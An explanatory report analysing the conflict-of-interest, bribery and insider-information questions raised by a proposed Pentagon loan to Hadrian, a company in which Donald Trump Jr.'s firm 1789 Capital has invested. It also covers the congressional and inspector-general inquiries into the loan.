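Critics of the proposed Hadrian loan may be claiming that a conflict of interest exists, that someone used influence, or that someone broke the law. These claims need different evidence, and proving one doesn't prove the others.

A conflict of interest exists when a private interest could bias an official decision, whether or not it does. The public evidence for one here is that 1789 Capital owns part of Hadrian, Trump Jr. is a partner at 1789, and the officials considering the loan work for his father. The size of the conflict is unknown because neither 1789's stake nor Trump Jr.'s share of the firm's profits is public.

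Proving influence would take evidence that someone pressed the Pentagon to make the loan, or that officials treated Hadrian better because of its investors. ProPublica found records of a White House request about Vulcan Elements, but no such record is known for Hadrian. To show that someone broke the law, a prosecutor would have to prove every element of a specific offense, and several of the relevant rules don't apply to a president's adult son.

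| Rule | Trump Jr. | The president | OSC staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal conflict-of-interest law | Doesn't apply | Exempt | Covers their own interests, not his |
| Impartiality regulations | Don't apply | Exempt | Forbid favoring Hadrian |
| Bribery law | Could apply if he took part in an exchange | Could apply, but immunity may block a case | Applies |
| Rules on nonpublic information | Could apply if he traded on a tip | Apply | Apply |

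### The criminal conflict-of-interest law

The main federal law on conflicts of interest is section 208 of the criminal code. *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (United States Code, 2009) bars an executive branch official from taking part "personally and substantially" in a matter in which he knows he has a financial interest. Approving a loan, recommending it and giving advice on it all count as taking part. The law treats the interests of an official's spouse, minor children, general partners and employer as his own, along with those of anyone he is negotiating with for a job.

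Adult children are not on that list, and Trump Jr. is 48. His father is also exempt because the definitions that go with section 208, which the Federal Labor Relations Authority reproduces, exclude the president from the terms "officer" and "employee". Neither adding adult children to section 208 nor removing the president's exemption would be enough by itself to make the section cover his son's investments.

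The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, similarly concludes in *Nine Solutions for Political Corruption* (2026) that few if any of the president's own financial entanglements are illegal, because he is exempt from ethics rules that bind most other federal officials. Richard Painter, the former White House ethics lawyer, made the same point about the president's cryptocurrency holdings, telling Martínez (2026), in *Former ethics lawyer says Trump's crypto poses 'clear conflict of interest'*, that any other executive branch official would be committing a violation. That comparison doesn't apply to Hadrian, because an ordinary official whose adult son had a stake in the company would not break section 208 just by working on its loan.

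The conflict-of-interest law covers OSC staff, but only for interests it treats as their own. An OSC lawyer who owned Hadrian shares or was discussing a job at 1789 would have to stay off the loan. The Office of Government Ethics requires a "close causal link" between the decision and the official's interest, according to its summary *18 U.S.C. § 208*. A loan worth nearly twice the company's value would easily meet that test.

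Section 208 also covers temporary advisers, known as special government employees. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) says OSC has relied since its early days on consultants who kept working for private investment firms. If such a consultant's firm owned Hadrian shares, the consultant would need a waiver to advise on the loan.

An official can get a waiver if the person who appointed him decides beforehand, in writing, that the interest is too small to affect his work. The agency must give a copy to anyone who asks, so reporters could request any waivers the Pentagon has granted to David Lorch, Steve Feinberg or the staff working on Hadrian. No such waivers are publicly known.

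Prosecutors rarely use the law. TRAC, a research group that tracks federal enforcement, lists two prosecutions in fiscal 2026 on its page *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*. The low number could mean most officials obey the law, or that violations are hard to detect.

### The impartiality regulations

Federal ethics regulations cover the appearance of bias as well as financial conflicts. If an official's close relative or recent employer is a party to a matter, and a reasonable person would question the official's impartiality, the official should step aside or get permission to continue. The regulations recommend the same process for other situations that could raise doubts about impartiality, such as a friendship with an investor.

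These rules depend on the official's own relationships. A loan officer who has never met Trump Jr. has no relationship with him to declare, even though Trump Jr.'s father is the president. Lorch's former job at Cerberus would matter only if Cerberus had some interest in the loan, and none is known. The president is exempt from this part of the regulations.

But the regulations also forbid federal employees from giving preferential treatment to any private organization or person. An OSC official who approved a weak loan to please the president, which is what the critics fear most, would break that rule even if nobody had asked for a favor.

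The rule is hard to enforce, because an official could approve the same loan for good reasons and only the motive would differ. The usual punishment is discipline by the agency, from a reprimand to dismissal, and the people who would impose it also work for the president.

### Bribery

Bribery law covers more people than section 208, including the president, who is exempt from section 208, but it requires an exchange. It is a crime to corruptly give an official something of value in return for an official act, or for the official to accept it. The payment can go to someone else, so money for a president's son could be a bribe if his father agreed to act in return. A prosecutor would still have to overcome the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling that presidents have broad immunity for official acts.

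1789's investment is not a bribe in itself. The firm gave Hadrian money and received shares, and no official is known to have received anything. The deal would look more like a bribe if Hadrian had sold the shares at a discount in return for help with the loan. Suppose other investors paid $100 a share in August and 1789 paid $60 for identical shares. The $40 discount would be something of value, but a prosecutor would still need evidence that an official had agreed to do something in return. There is no public evidence of a discount or of such an agreement. Hadrian could largely settle whether there was a discount by publishing what each investor paid.

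Chris Power's donations to Republican groups raise a similar question. Courts generally treat a campaign donation as a bribe only if it was made in exchange for an explicit promise of official action, not just in the hope of goodwill.

Prosecutors also find it hard to charge people outside government with selling their influence. In 2023 the Supreme Court overturned the fraud conviction of Joseph Percoco, a longtime aide to New York's governor, who had taken $35,000 to help a developer while he was temporarily out of office. The Court held that the jury instructions, which relied on his clout with state officials, were too vague. No public evidence shows that Hadrian paid Trump Jr. to lobby for it, and even such a payment might not be a crime unless an official shared in it.

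### Nonpublic information

The rules on inside information are the most likely to apply to Trump Jr., because they cover private citizens who trade. Federal employees may not use confidential government information for their own gain or pass it on for someone else's. Under securities law, a person who buys shares on a tip can be liable if he knew the source had broken a duty of confidentiality for some personal benefit. In 2016 the Supreme Court confirmed that giving a tip to a relative who trades on it can count as such a benefit. The 2012 STOCK Act makes clear that the president has a duty not to misuse such information.

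Jamie Raskin, the House Democrat investigating 1789, wants to know whether Trump Jr. used inside information to anticipate or arrange government decisions (Swenson, 2026, *House Democrat expands investigation into Donald Trump Jr.'s investment firm*). Raskin writes that Hadrian received its first federal contracts, from the Navy and Army, in March 2026, after 1789 had invested.

The order of events fits his theory, but whether 1789 did anything wrong depends on what it knew and who told it. If a Navy official told the firm in July 2025 that Hadrian would win a contract, buying shares on that tip could be illegal. If 1789 was only responding to that month's budget law, it did nothing wrong.

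The August 2026 purchase is more complicated because loan talks may have begun by then. If they had, Hadrian could have told all the investors about them. That would be normal for a company raising money, and 1789 would have had no advantage over Hadrian, which was selling it the shares. The purchase would be suspicious if an official had privately told 1789 something Hadrian didn't know, such as that the Pentagon had decided to approve the loan.

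In an October 2025 remark quoted by Senator Elizabeth Warren, Trump Jr. said his firm understands the administration well because "we helped craft some of that messaging". Knowing an administration's general priorities isn't inside information, and campaign messages are meant for the public. The remark is better evidence that he is close to policymakers than that anyone gave him a tip.

### The critics' best argument

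The critics' best argument is that officials may favor the president's son without a tip, a payment or even a phone call, because they know who he is and their jobs depend on the president. Painter has said that people in government don't want to upset the president's children. Virginia Canter, an ethics lawyer at the advocacy group Democracy Defenders Fund, points out in the group's *New DDF Report Maps Trump Family's Potential Conflicts of Interest* (2026) that agencies awarding defense contracts "answer to the president himself".

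An official's incentives would favor approving the loan. An official who refused it might worry about being fired next month. If the official approved it and Hadrian defaulted, taxpayers would bear the loss, probably years after the official had left. Even a small worry about being fired could tip a close decision.

If the Pentagon's loan documents cite Hadrian's August funding round, as Erfan reports, officials could hardly have missed 1789's involvement.

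Some officials may also owe their jobs partly to Trump Jr. When he helped screen candidates for senior Pentagon posts, he looked for people who wanted to spend more on drones, according to press reports cited in Senator Elizabeth Warren's January letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Hadrian's new factories would make drones, among other things. An official who shared Trump Jr.'s enthusiasm for drones might sincerely support the loan without thinking about 1789. That wouldn't be corrupt, but Trump Jr. would have helped choose an official whose views suited his investments. It isn't known whether he screened anyone working on the Hadrian loan.

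Warren's letter also lists more than $70 million in Pentagon contracts for 1789's companies between April and November 2025, including $45 million for the chipmaker Cerebras. The Pentagon spends over $400 billion a year on contracts, so these are less than 0.02% of the total. They add little to the suspicion raised by the Vulcan loan and Hadrian's much larger Navy contract.

Ethics specialists have mostly not alleged that Trump Jr. intervened. Kedric Payne of the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, said nobody knew for certain whether the president had influenced the Vulcan loan, but that it fell under a "cloud of conflicts of interest". CREW's *Defense IG should investigate $620 million loan to company*, a complaint summary from another watchdog, acknowledges that public reporting contains no evidence that Trump Jr. or 1789 discussed that loan with officials.

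The argument is weak in one respect, because critics can make almost any outcome fit it. If OSC approves the loan, they can say its staff were deferential, and if it refuses, they can say publicity scared it off. It would be easier to test whether OSC offered Hadrian easier terms than similar borrowers, whether its managers overruled the staff who doubted that Hadrian could hire fast enough, or whether internal emails mention Trump Jr. by name. Evidence of any of these would make favoritism considerably more likely.

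### Do the denials answer it?

When ProPublica asked whether the White House, Trump Jr. or 1789 had lobbied for the loan, the Pentagon replied that investors and political connections play "absolutely no role" in its funding decisions, as Kimmins reported. This doesn't directly answer the question, because someone could have lobbied without affecting the decision. It also seems to be a stock reply, since the Pentagon gave ProPublica the same sentence in May about the Vulcan loan.

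The other denials are about what Trump Jr. and his firm did. His lawyer, Alan Garten, said Trump Jr. had played no role in Hadrian being considered for any contract and has nothing to do with its operations. 1789 said it stays out of the government contracts its companies seek. Even if both statements are true, the critics could still be right, because neither Trump Jr. nor 1789 can know why an OSC official favors a loan.

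Only the Pentagon could answer that point, and it would have to describe how it protects its staff from this kind of pressure. After the Vulcan loan, it told senators about a check of financial disclosure forms. That check might catch an employee who owns Hadrian shares, but not one who is afraid of annoying the president.

Trump Jr. defended his business career at an Axios event on 17 November, a week before the Hadrian talks became public. He said it wasn't realistic to expect him to "sit in a corner, suck my thumb" for up to 12 years until his family left politics (Lotz, 2026, *Trump Jr. denies corruption allegations against venture capital firm*). Asked about the appearance of corruption, he replied, "I can see what they're saying. It doesn't make it so." He also pointed to his business education and said members of other political families had done similar or worse things with no business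 background.

Trump Jr. is right that an appearance of corruption doesn't prove corruption, and a president's adult children need to earn a living. But he could do so by investing in companies that don't seek federal money. His business background may explain why 1789 wanted him, but experience doesn't change how much an investor gains from a government loan. Other families' behavior doesn't reduce this conflict either. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that the Trump family's enrichment is unprecedented in scale in the United States, citing a Forbes estimate that Trump Jr.'s wealth grew sixfold in 2025.

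Republican allies have emphasized that Trump Jr. holds no office. Tom Emmer, the third-ranking House Republican, called him a private citizen in September, according to Raw Story's *'He is a private citizen!' GOP leader comes unglued* (2026), though that dispute was about Trump Jr.'s ties to a Russian oligarch. Emmer's description is accurate and explains why section 208 doesn't apply, but officials could still favor a private citizen. No independent ethics specialist is known to have defended 1789's investments in companies seeking Pentagon money.

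At the Axios event, 1789's president, Omeed Malik, complained about having to "prove a negative". It would be unfair to demand proof that no official was ever influenced, but 1789 could publish its contacts with the Pentagon and the White House, which would at least let outsiders check its claim that it stays out of contracts.

### Disclosure, recusal and divestment

Disclosure would be the easiest remedy. If 1789 published the size of its Hadrian stake and Trump Jr.'s share of the profits, outsiders could tell whether he might gain $100,000 or $10 million from the loan. But disclosure wouldn't remove the conflict, and could slightly worsen it because officials would also learn how much their decision was worth to the president's son.

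Trump Jr. could recuse himself from 1789's work on Hadrian, but that would do little good if he still received a share of the gains. Officials who are his friends, or who got their jobs with his help, could also step aside. The president could promise in writing not to discuss the loan, which would make direct pressure less likely. But the officials' replacements would still work for the president, so recusal can't fully answer the critics' best argument. A review by outside credit experts, with their recommendation made public, would help more because the experts wouldn't depend on the president for their jobs.

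Divestment would remove the financial interest itself. 1789 could sell its Hadrian shares, but its clients would then miss any future gains, and if the sale came after the loan became likely, the price might already include much of the profit from the loan. A simpler option would be for Trump Jr. to give up his share of 1789's profits on Hadrian. In the earlier example of a 5% stake in a company that doubles in value, he would give up about $8.7 million, while 1789's clients would keep their $315 million. His share would have to go to charity or back to the clients, because otherwise his partners would gain from it. He would still benefit a little from working at a more successful firm.

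These steps are voluntary, and Congress could make some of them compulsory. Democracy Defenders Fund proposes barring the president and his family from holding stakes in companies with federal contracts, with limited exceptions. The ban would cover Hadrian because of its Navy and Army work. The exceptions would need careful drafting, since anyone with an ordinary stock market fund owns a little of Lockheed Martin.

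Congress has also restricted the borrower instead of the family. The CARES Act, the pandemic relief law of March 2020, barred companies from one of its main lending programs if the president, certain other senior officials or their close relatives, including adult children, held at least 20% of any class of shares. That rule would probably not cover Hadrian, because 1789's total stake is likely well below 20% and Trump Jr. is only one of 1789's partners. A version for OSC would need a much lower threshold and would have to count profits that relatives receive through investment funds.

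## How are Congress and the Pentagon's inspector general investigating?

Jamie Raskin, a House Democrat, is investigating 1789 Capital and several companies it backs, including Hadrian. The Pentagon's inspector general is auditing how the department makes awards. Both inquiries began before ProPublica reported the proposed loan, so neither was started to examine it. Raskin can't force anyone to hand over records until January, when Democrats take control of Congress.

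### Raskin's letters

Raskin opened his inquiry on 26 August 2026 with a letter to 1789. He asked for its communications with federal officials, its research on the companies it backs, records about its relationship with Trump Jr. and a list of its investments, according to House Judiciary Committee Democrats. He also told the firm to preserve its messages with the administration, including any on encrypted apps. The deadline was 9 September, Common Dreams reported.

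The letter described "clear violations" of laws against fraud, political insider trading and government conflicts of interest. That claim went beyond Raskin's evidence, because he was still asking for records that might show whether anyone had given 1789 inside information. He also quoted the president as saying that his oldest sons have "inside information" with "almost anything they do". The president may have been admitting this, or complaining that people will find any business his sons choose suspicious.

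On 23 November, Raskin wrote to Hadrian's chief executive, Chris Power. He argues that an unproven company won nearly $1 billion in military contracts within a year of taking 1789's money. In the letter, he alleges that in 2024 Hadrian had one factory and "no history of fulfilling government contracts", NPR reported. He also says that Power gave tens of thousands of dollars to Trump-aligned groups before the 2024 election.

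Some of this is weaker than it sounds. The $1 billion is roughly the most the Navy and Army contracts could be worth, and Hadrian may receive less. Hadrian may also have made military parts as a subcontractor before it won its own federal contracts.

Power's early donations complicate Raskin's theory because he made them before Trump Jr. joined 1789 and before the firm invested in Hadrian. If officials did favor Hadrian for political reasons, Power's own support for the president might explain it without 1789's involvement. NPR also notes that political donations are constitutionally protected and not necessarily evidence of wrongdoing.

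Raskin asked Hadrian to preserve its records and to send him two years of communications with 1789, along with other documents, according to Swenson. That period starts in late November 2024, shortly after Trump Jr. joined 1789, and covers all three of 1789's known investments in Hadrian and the months when the loan talks probably took place. Raskin wrote the day before the talks became public, but his request should still cover any written messages between Hadrian and 1789 about the loan.

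News coverage of the letter doesn't give a deadline. If Raskin allowed Hadrian two weeks, as he did 1789 Capital, the records would be due on 7 December.

Raskin sent similar letters to three other companies. Juul Labs won federal clearance to keep selling its e-cigarettes in July 2025, four months after 1789 took a stake in the company. GrabAGun, an online gun seller, went public with 1789's help and put Trump Jr. on its board. In House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Raskin Demands Records From Four Companies* (2026), Raskin accuses the administration of reversing its regulatory policy to rescue the betting site Polymarket.

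Raskin calls the timing of these investments suspiciously "serendipitous". But he seems to have picked the four companies because the government had helped them, so they aren't evidence of how often the government helps companies that 1789 backs. If 1789 has invested in 40 companies and four received a valuable federal decision soon afterward, luck is a more plausible explanation than if it has invested in six. In August, Raskin requested the full list of 1789's investments, which would help to determine how plausible luck is.

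### What 1789 says in reply

A lawyer, AJ Merton, gave 1789's first response, saying that putting press clippings on congressional letterhead "does not turn news headlines into evidence". On 9 September, the day of Raskin's deadline, 1789's lawyers sent a longer letter accusing him of confusing separate companies and misdescribing deals, according to Axios' *1789 Capital fires back at Congressional inquiry* (2026). They wrote that the firm welcomes legitimate oversight but "has no intention of being held hostage to political gamesmanship".

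One of their corrections concerns PublicSquare, a conservative online marketplace. Raskin had written that 1789 took the company public, but PublicSquare merged with Colombier Acquisition Corp., a shell company already listed on the stock market. The correction is fair, but it does little to weaken the broader point about the people involved, because Omeed Malik, 1789's president, also led Colombier. The correction is also unrelated to Hadrian.

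The lawyers' more substantial claim is that 1789's success comes from an investment strategy it adopted long before the 2024 election. The firm existed before the election, but in 2023 it was still presenting itself as an "anti-woke" investor. Internal papers from before November 2024 that discussed investing in defense manufacturing would make the claim much more convincing. 1789 could publish any such papers without revealing anything about its clients.

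The firm also objected that Raskin had made accusations and then demanded confidential records in the hope of finding support for them. That is a reasonable criticism of his language but a weaker reason for withholding the records, because outsiders have no other way to learn how a private firm chose its investments or whom it spoke to.

A spokesperson for the committee's Democrats dismissed the September letter as "not worth the paper it is printed on" and said the inquiry would continue. In November, 1789's attorney Bill Burck complained that Raskin "never bothered to reply" to the letter. Burck called the new requests "personal attacks untethered to actual evidence".

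Hadrian did not answer NPR's request for comment on Raskin's letter and has made no known public statement about whether it will cooperate. Juul confirmed receiving its letter.

### The inspector general's audit

The inspector general, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, announced the audit on 20 November as project D2027-D000AH-0030.000. Democrats had already complained about $3.2 billion in awards to companies linked to the president's sons, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Audit Targets 'Improper Influence' Risks After Trump Sons-Linked Firms Secured $3.2B* (2026). A $15 billion loan to Hadrian would be nearly five times that total.

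The auditors will check whether the department followed the law in making awards and will look in particular at its "controls for preventing improper influence and safeguarding nonpublic information", according to the announcement quoted by Dewey. Controls are routines that make misconduct harder to commit or easier to detect. For example, the Pentagon could require staff to record every call from the White House about a company seeking money, and it could keep a log of who opened the files on an award before it was announced.

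The audit will cover a sample of contracts, loans, equity investments and "other transactions", which are agreements exempt from many of the usual purchasing rules. The auditors plan to prioritize expensive awards. They also want to include every military service and a range of industries, such as rare earths, drones, rocketry and "super intelligence".

The Hadrian loan may fall outside this audit because there is no award to examine yet. The loan to Vulcan Elements is a more obvious choice because it is large and pays for rare-earth magnets, but it is a conditional commitment, which the auditors would have to count as an award. They could also choose Hadrian's Navy contract, which is worth up to $900 million, but shipbuilding isn't one of the industries the announcement lists.

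If OSC signed the Hadrian loan during the audit, the auditors could add it to their sample, but the announcement doesn't require them to. Audits of this size often take a year or more, so the results might arrive too late to affect the decision.

An audit of controls can also find serious weaknesses without establishing whether anyone exploited them. Suppose the auditors examined 30 awards and found no record of outside contacts for 12. The Pentagon couldn't rule out political pressure in those 12 cases, but the auditors wouldn't have shown that there was any. If they found signs of a crime, they could refer them to the inspector general's criminal investigators.

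The inspector general has a legal right to see the Pentagon's records, which Congress often struggles to obtain. But the office is not fully independent of the administration. The president can remove an inspector general, and Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025. The defense secretary can also stop an audit that needs certain national security information, although the law then requires a report to Congress.

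### Subpoenas from January

As the senior Democrat in the minority, Raskin cannot issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to produce records or testify. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) noted this when he was pursuing a different inquiry. He expects to chair the House Judiciary Committee from January 2027, and recent House rules normally let a chair issue subpoenas without a vote. Senator Richard Blumenthal expects to lead the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, so the two could investigate Hadrian separately or together.

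The administration has made it riskier for contractors to cooperate with Congress. On 20 November, three days before Raskin wrote to Hadrian, President Trump signed Executive Order 14439. Federal contractors must immediately tell the White House about any congressional request concerning their work with the executive branch, according to ABC News' *Trump orders federal contractors to coordinate with White House on congressional inquiries* (2026). They must also follow instructions to withhold communications that the administration considers privileged. A contractor that refuses could lose its contracts and its eligibility for new ones.

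The White House argues that agencies can't share sensitive information with contractors if it might reach outsiders through Congress. That concern is sensible for missile designs, but much less so for Hadrian's emails with its investors.

Tillipman (2026) writes in *Trump’s new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress’ oversight authority* that the order leaves contractors choosing between "an existential risk to their business today and contempt proceedings tomorrow". For Hadrian, the immediate risk is to contracts worth up to $980 million and perhaps also to the loan.

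In a 3 December letter published by House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026), Raskin and Blumenthal demanded that the president withdraw the order, which they called criminal witness intimidation. They pointed out that the witness-tampering law can apply even if the testimony is privileged and no proceeding has begun. They also threatened civil action under RICO, a law written to fight organized crime.

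The letter probably overstates how exposed the president is to lawsuits. It relies on *Clinton v. Jones* (1997), in which the Supreme Court let a lawsuit proceed against a sitting president, but that suit concerned events before he took office. In 1982 the Court ruled that presidents can't be sued for damages over their official acts, and signing an executive order is an official act. A contractor would probably have a better chance of getting a court to stop agencies from enforcing the order.

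Raskin could avoid part of this fight by subpoenaing 1789 Capital, which should have its own copies of any emails it exchanged with Hadrian. The order covers contractors and their subcontractors, and 1789 isn't known to be either.

If 1789 still refused, the House could vote to hold it in contempt and ask the Justice Department to prosecute, but that department answers to the president. Peter Navarro went to prison for defying a congressional subpoena because the Justice Department under President Biden chose to prosecute him.

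The House could also sue, but that can take years. It went to court in 2019 to make Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, testify, and he didn't appear until June 2021, after Trump had left office. Trump Jr. joined his father in suing to block House subpoenas to Deutsche Bank in 2019, and the House still didn't have the family's records when that Congress ended.

A court would ask whether the subpoena served a valid legislative purpose. Congress may gather information to help it write laws, but it may not run a criminal investigation. 1789's lawyers could therefore cite Raskin's talk of "clear violations" to argue that the subpoena serves an improper purpose. He would have a stronger case if he tied each request to a possible change in the law, such as a ban on OSC loans to companies in which the president's relatives have a stake.

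The table compares what the House committee and the inspector general could obtain.

| Records | House committee, from January | Inspector general |
|---|---|---|
| Emails between Hadrian and 1789 | Could subpoena either company | Could seek them if they concerned a sampled award |
| OSC's files on the loan | Could subpoena them, but the White House might claim privilege | Has a legal right to see them |
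| White House messages to OSC | Could subpoena them, with a privilege fight likely | Can read the Pentagon's copies |
| Trump Jr.'s share of 1789's profits | Could subpoena 1789 | Probably outside the audit |

### Hearings and funding

Democrats could hold public hearings on the loan as soon as they organize their committees. The most useful witness would probably be David Lorch, OSC's director, or one of the staff who questioned Hadrian's ability to expand. But ABC News reported that the White House counsel, Will Scharf, has told agencies to get explicit permission before letting employees testify. The administration could refuse, or send a senior official who knows little about the loan.

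Committees could instead call Power, Malik or former OSC employees. None of them would need an agency's permission to appear, though former officials might face a privilege claim over what they learned in government. Any witness could refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them. A hearing could still establish basic facts, such as when Hadrian first approached the Pentagon and who would owe the money.

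Congress has more direct power over the loan through its control of spending. It could bar OSC from funding companies linked to the president's family, or require outside credit experts to review any loan above $5 billion before it is made. The president could veto such a bill, and Democrats don't have the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. They could attach either measure to a large defense spending bill that he would be reluctant to reject, though he might still veto it and blame Democrats for the delay.

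Congress can refuse new money more easily because that doesn't require the president's signature. OSC could still use whatever remains of its existing appropriation, which might cover the Hadrian loan if officials judged the company a safe borrower. Otherwise, OSC would have to ask Congress for more.

The administration's simplest way around any funding limit would be to sign the loan before the limit became law. A binding agreement would be hard for Congress to undo, and the government might owe Hadrian damages for breaking it. A conditional commitment would be easier to stop.

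### Reactions to the Hadrian report

Before the loan talks became public, Democrats had promised to examine awards to companies with ties to the Trump family. Raskin and Blumenthal have since listed Hadrian among the companies and people involved in what they call "shady dealing" with the administration. Their letter of 3 December doesn't mention the loan or offer new evidence about Hadrian.

No Republican member of Congress is known to have commented on ProPublica's Hadrian report by early December. It was published two days before Thanksgiving, so the holiday may partly explain the silence. Republicans also have reasons to avoid the subject, since criticizing the loan would mean criticizing the president's family, and defending it would mean supporting an unusually large federal loan to a young company. Comments from Roger Wicker and the four Alabama Republicans who attended the opening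 of Hadrian's submarine-parts plant would be especially relevant, because they have publicly supported the company's work and Wicker's committee oversees the Pentagon.
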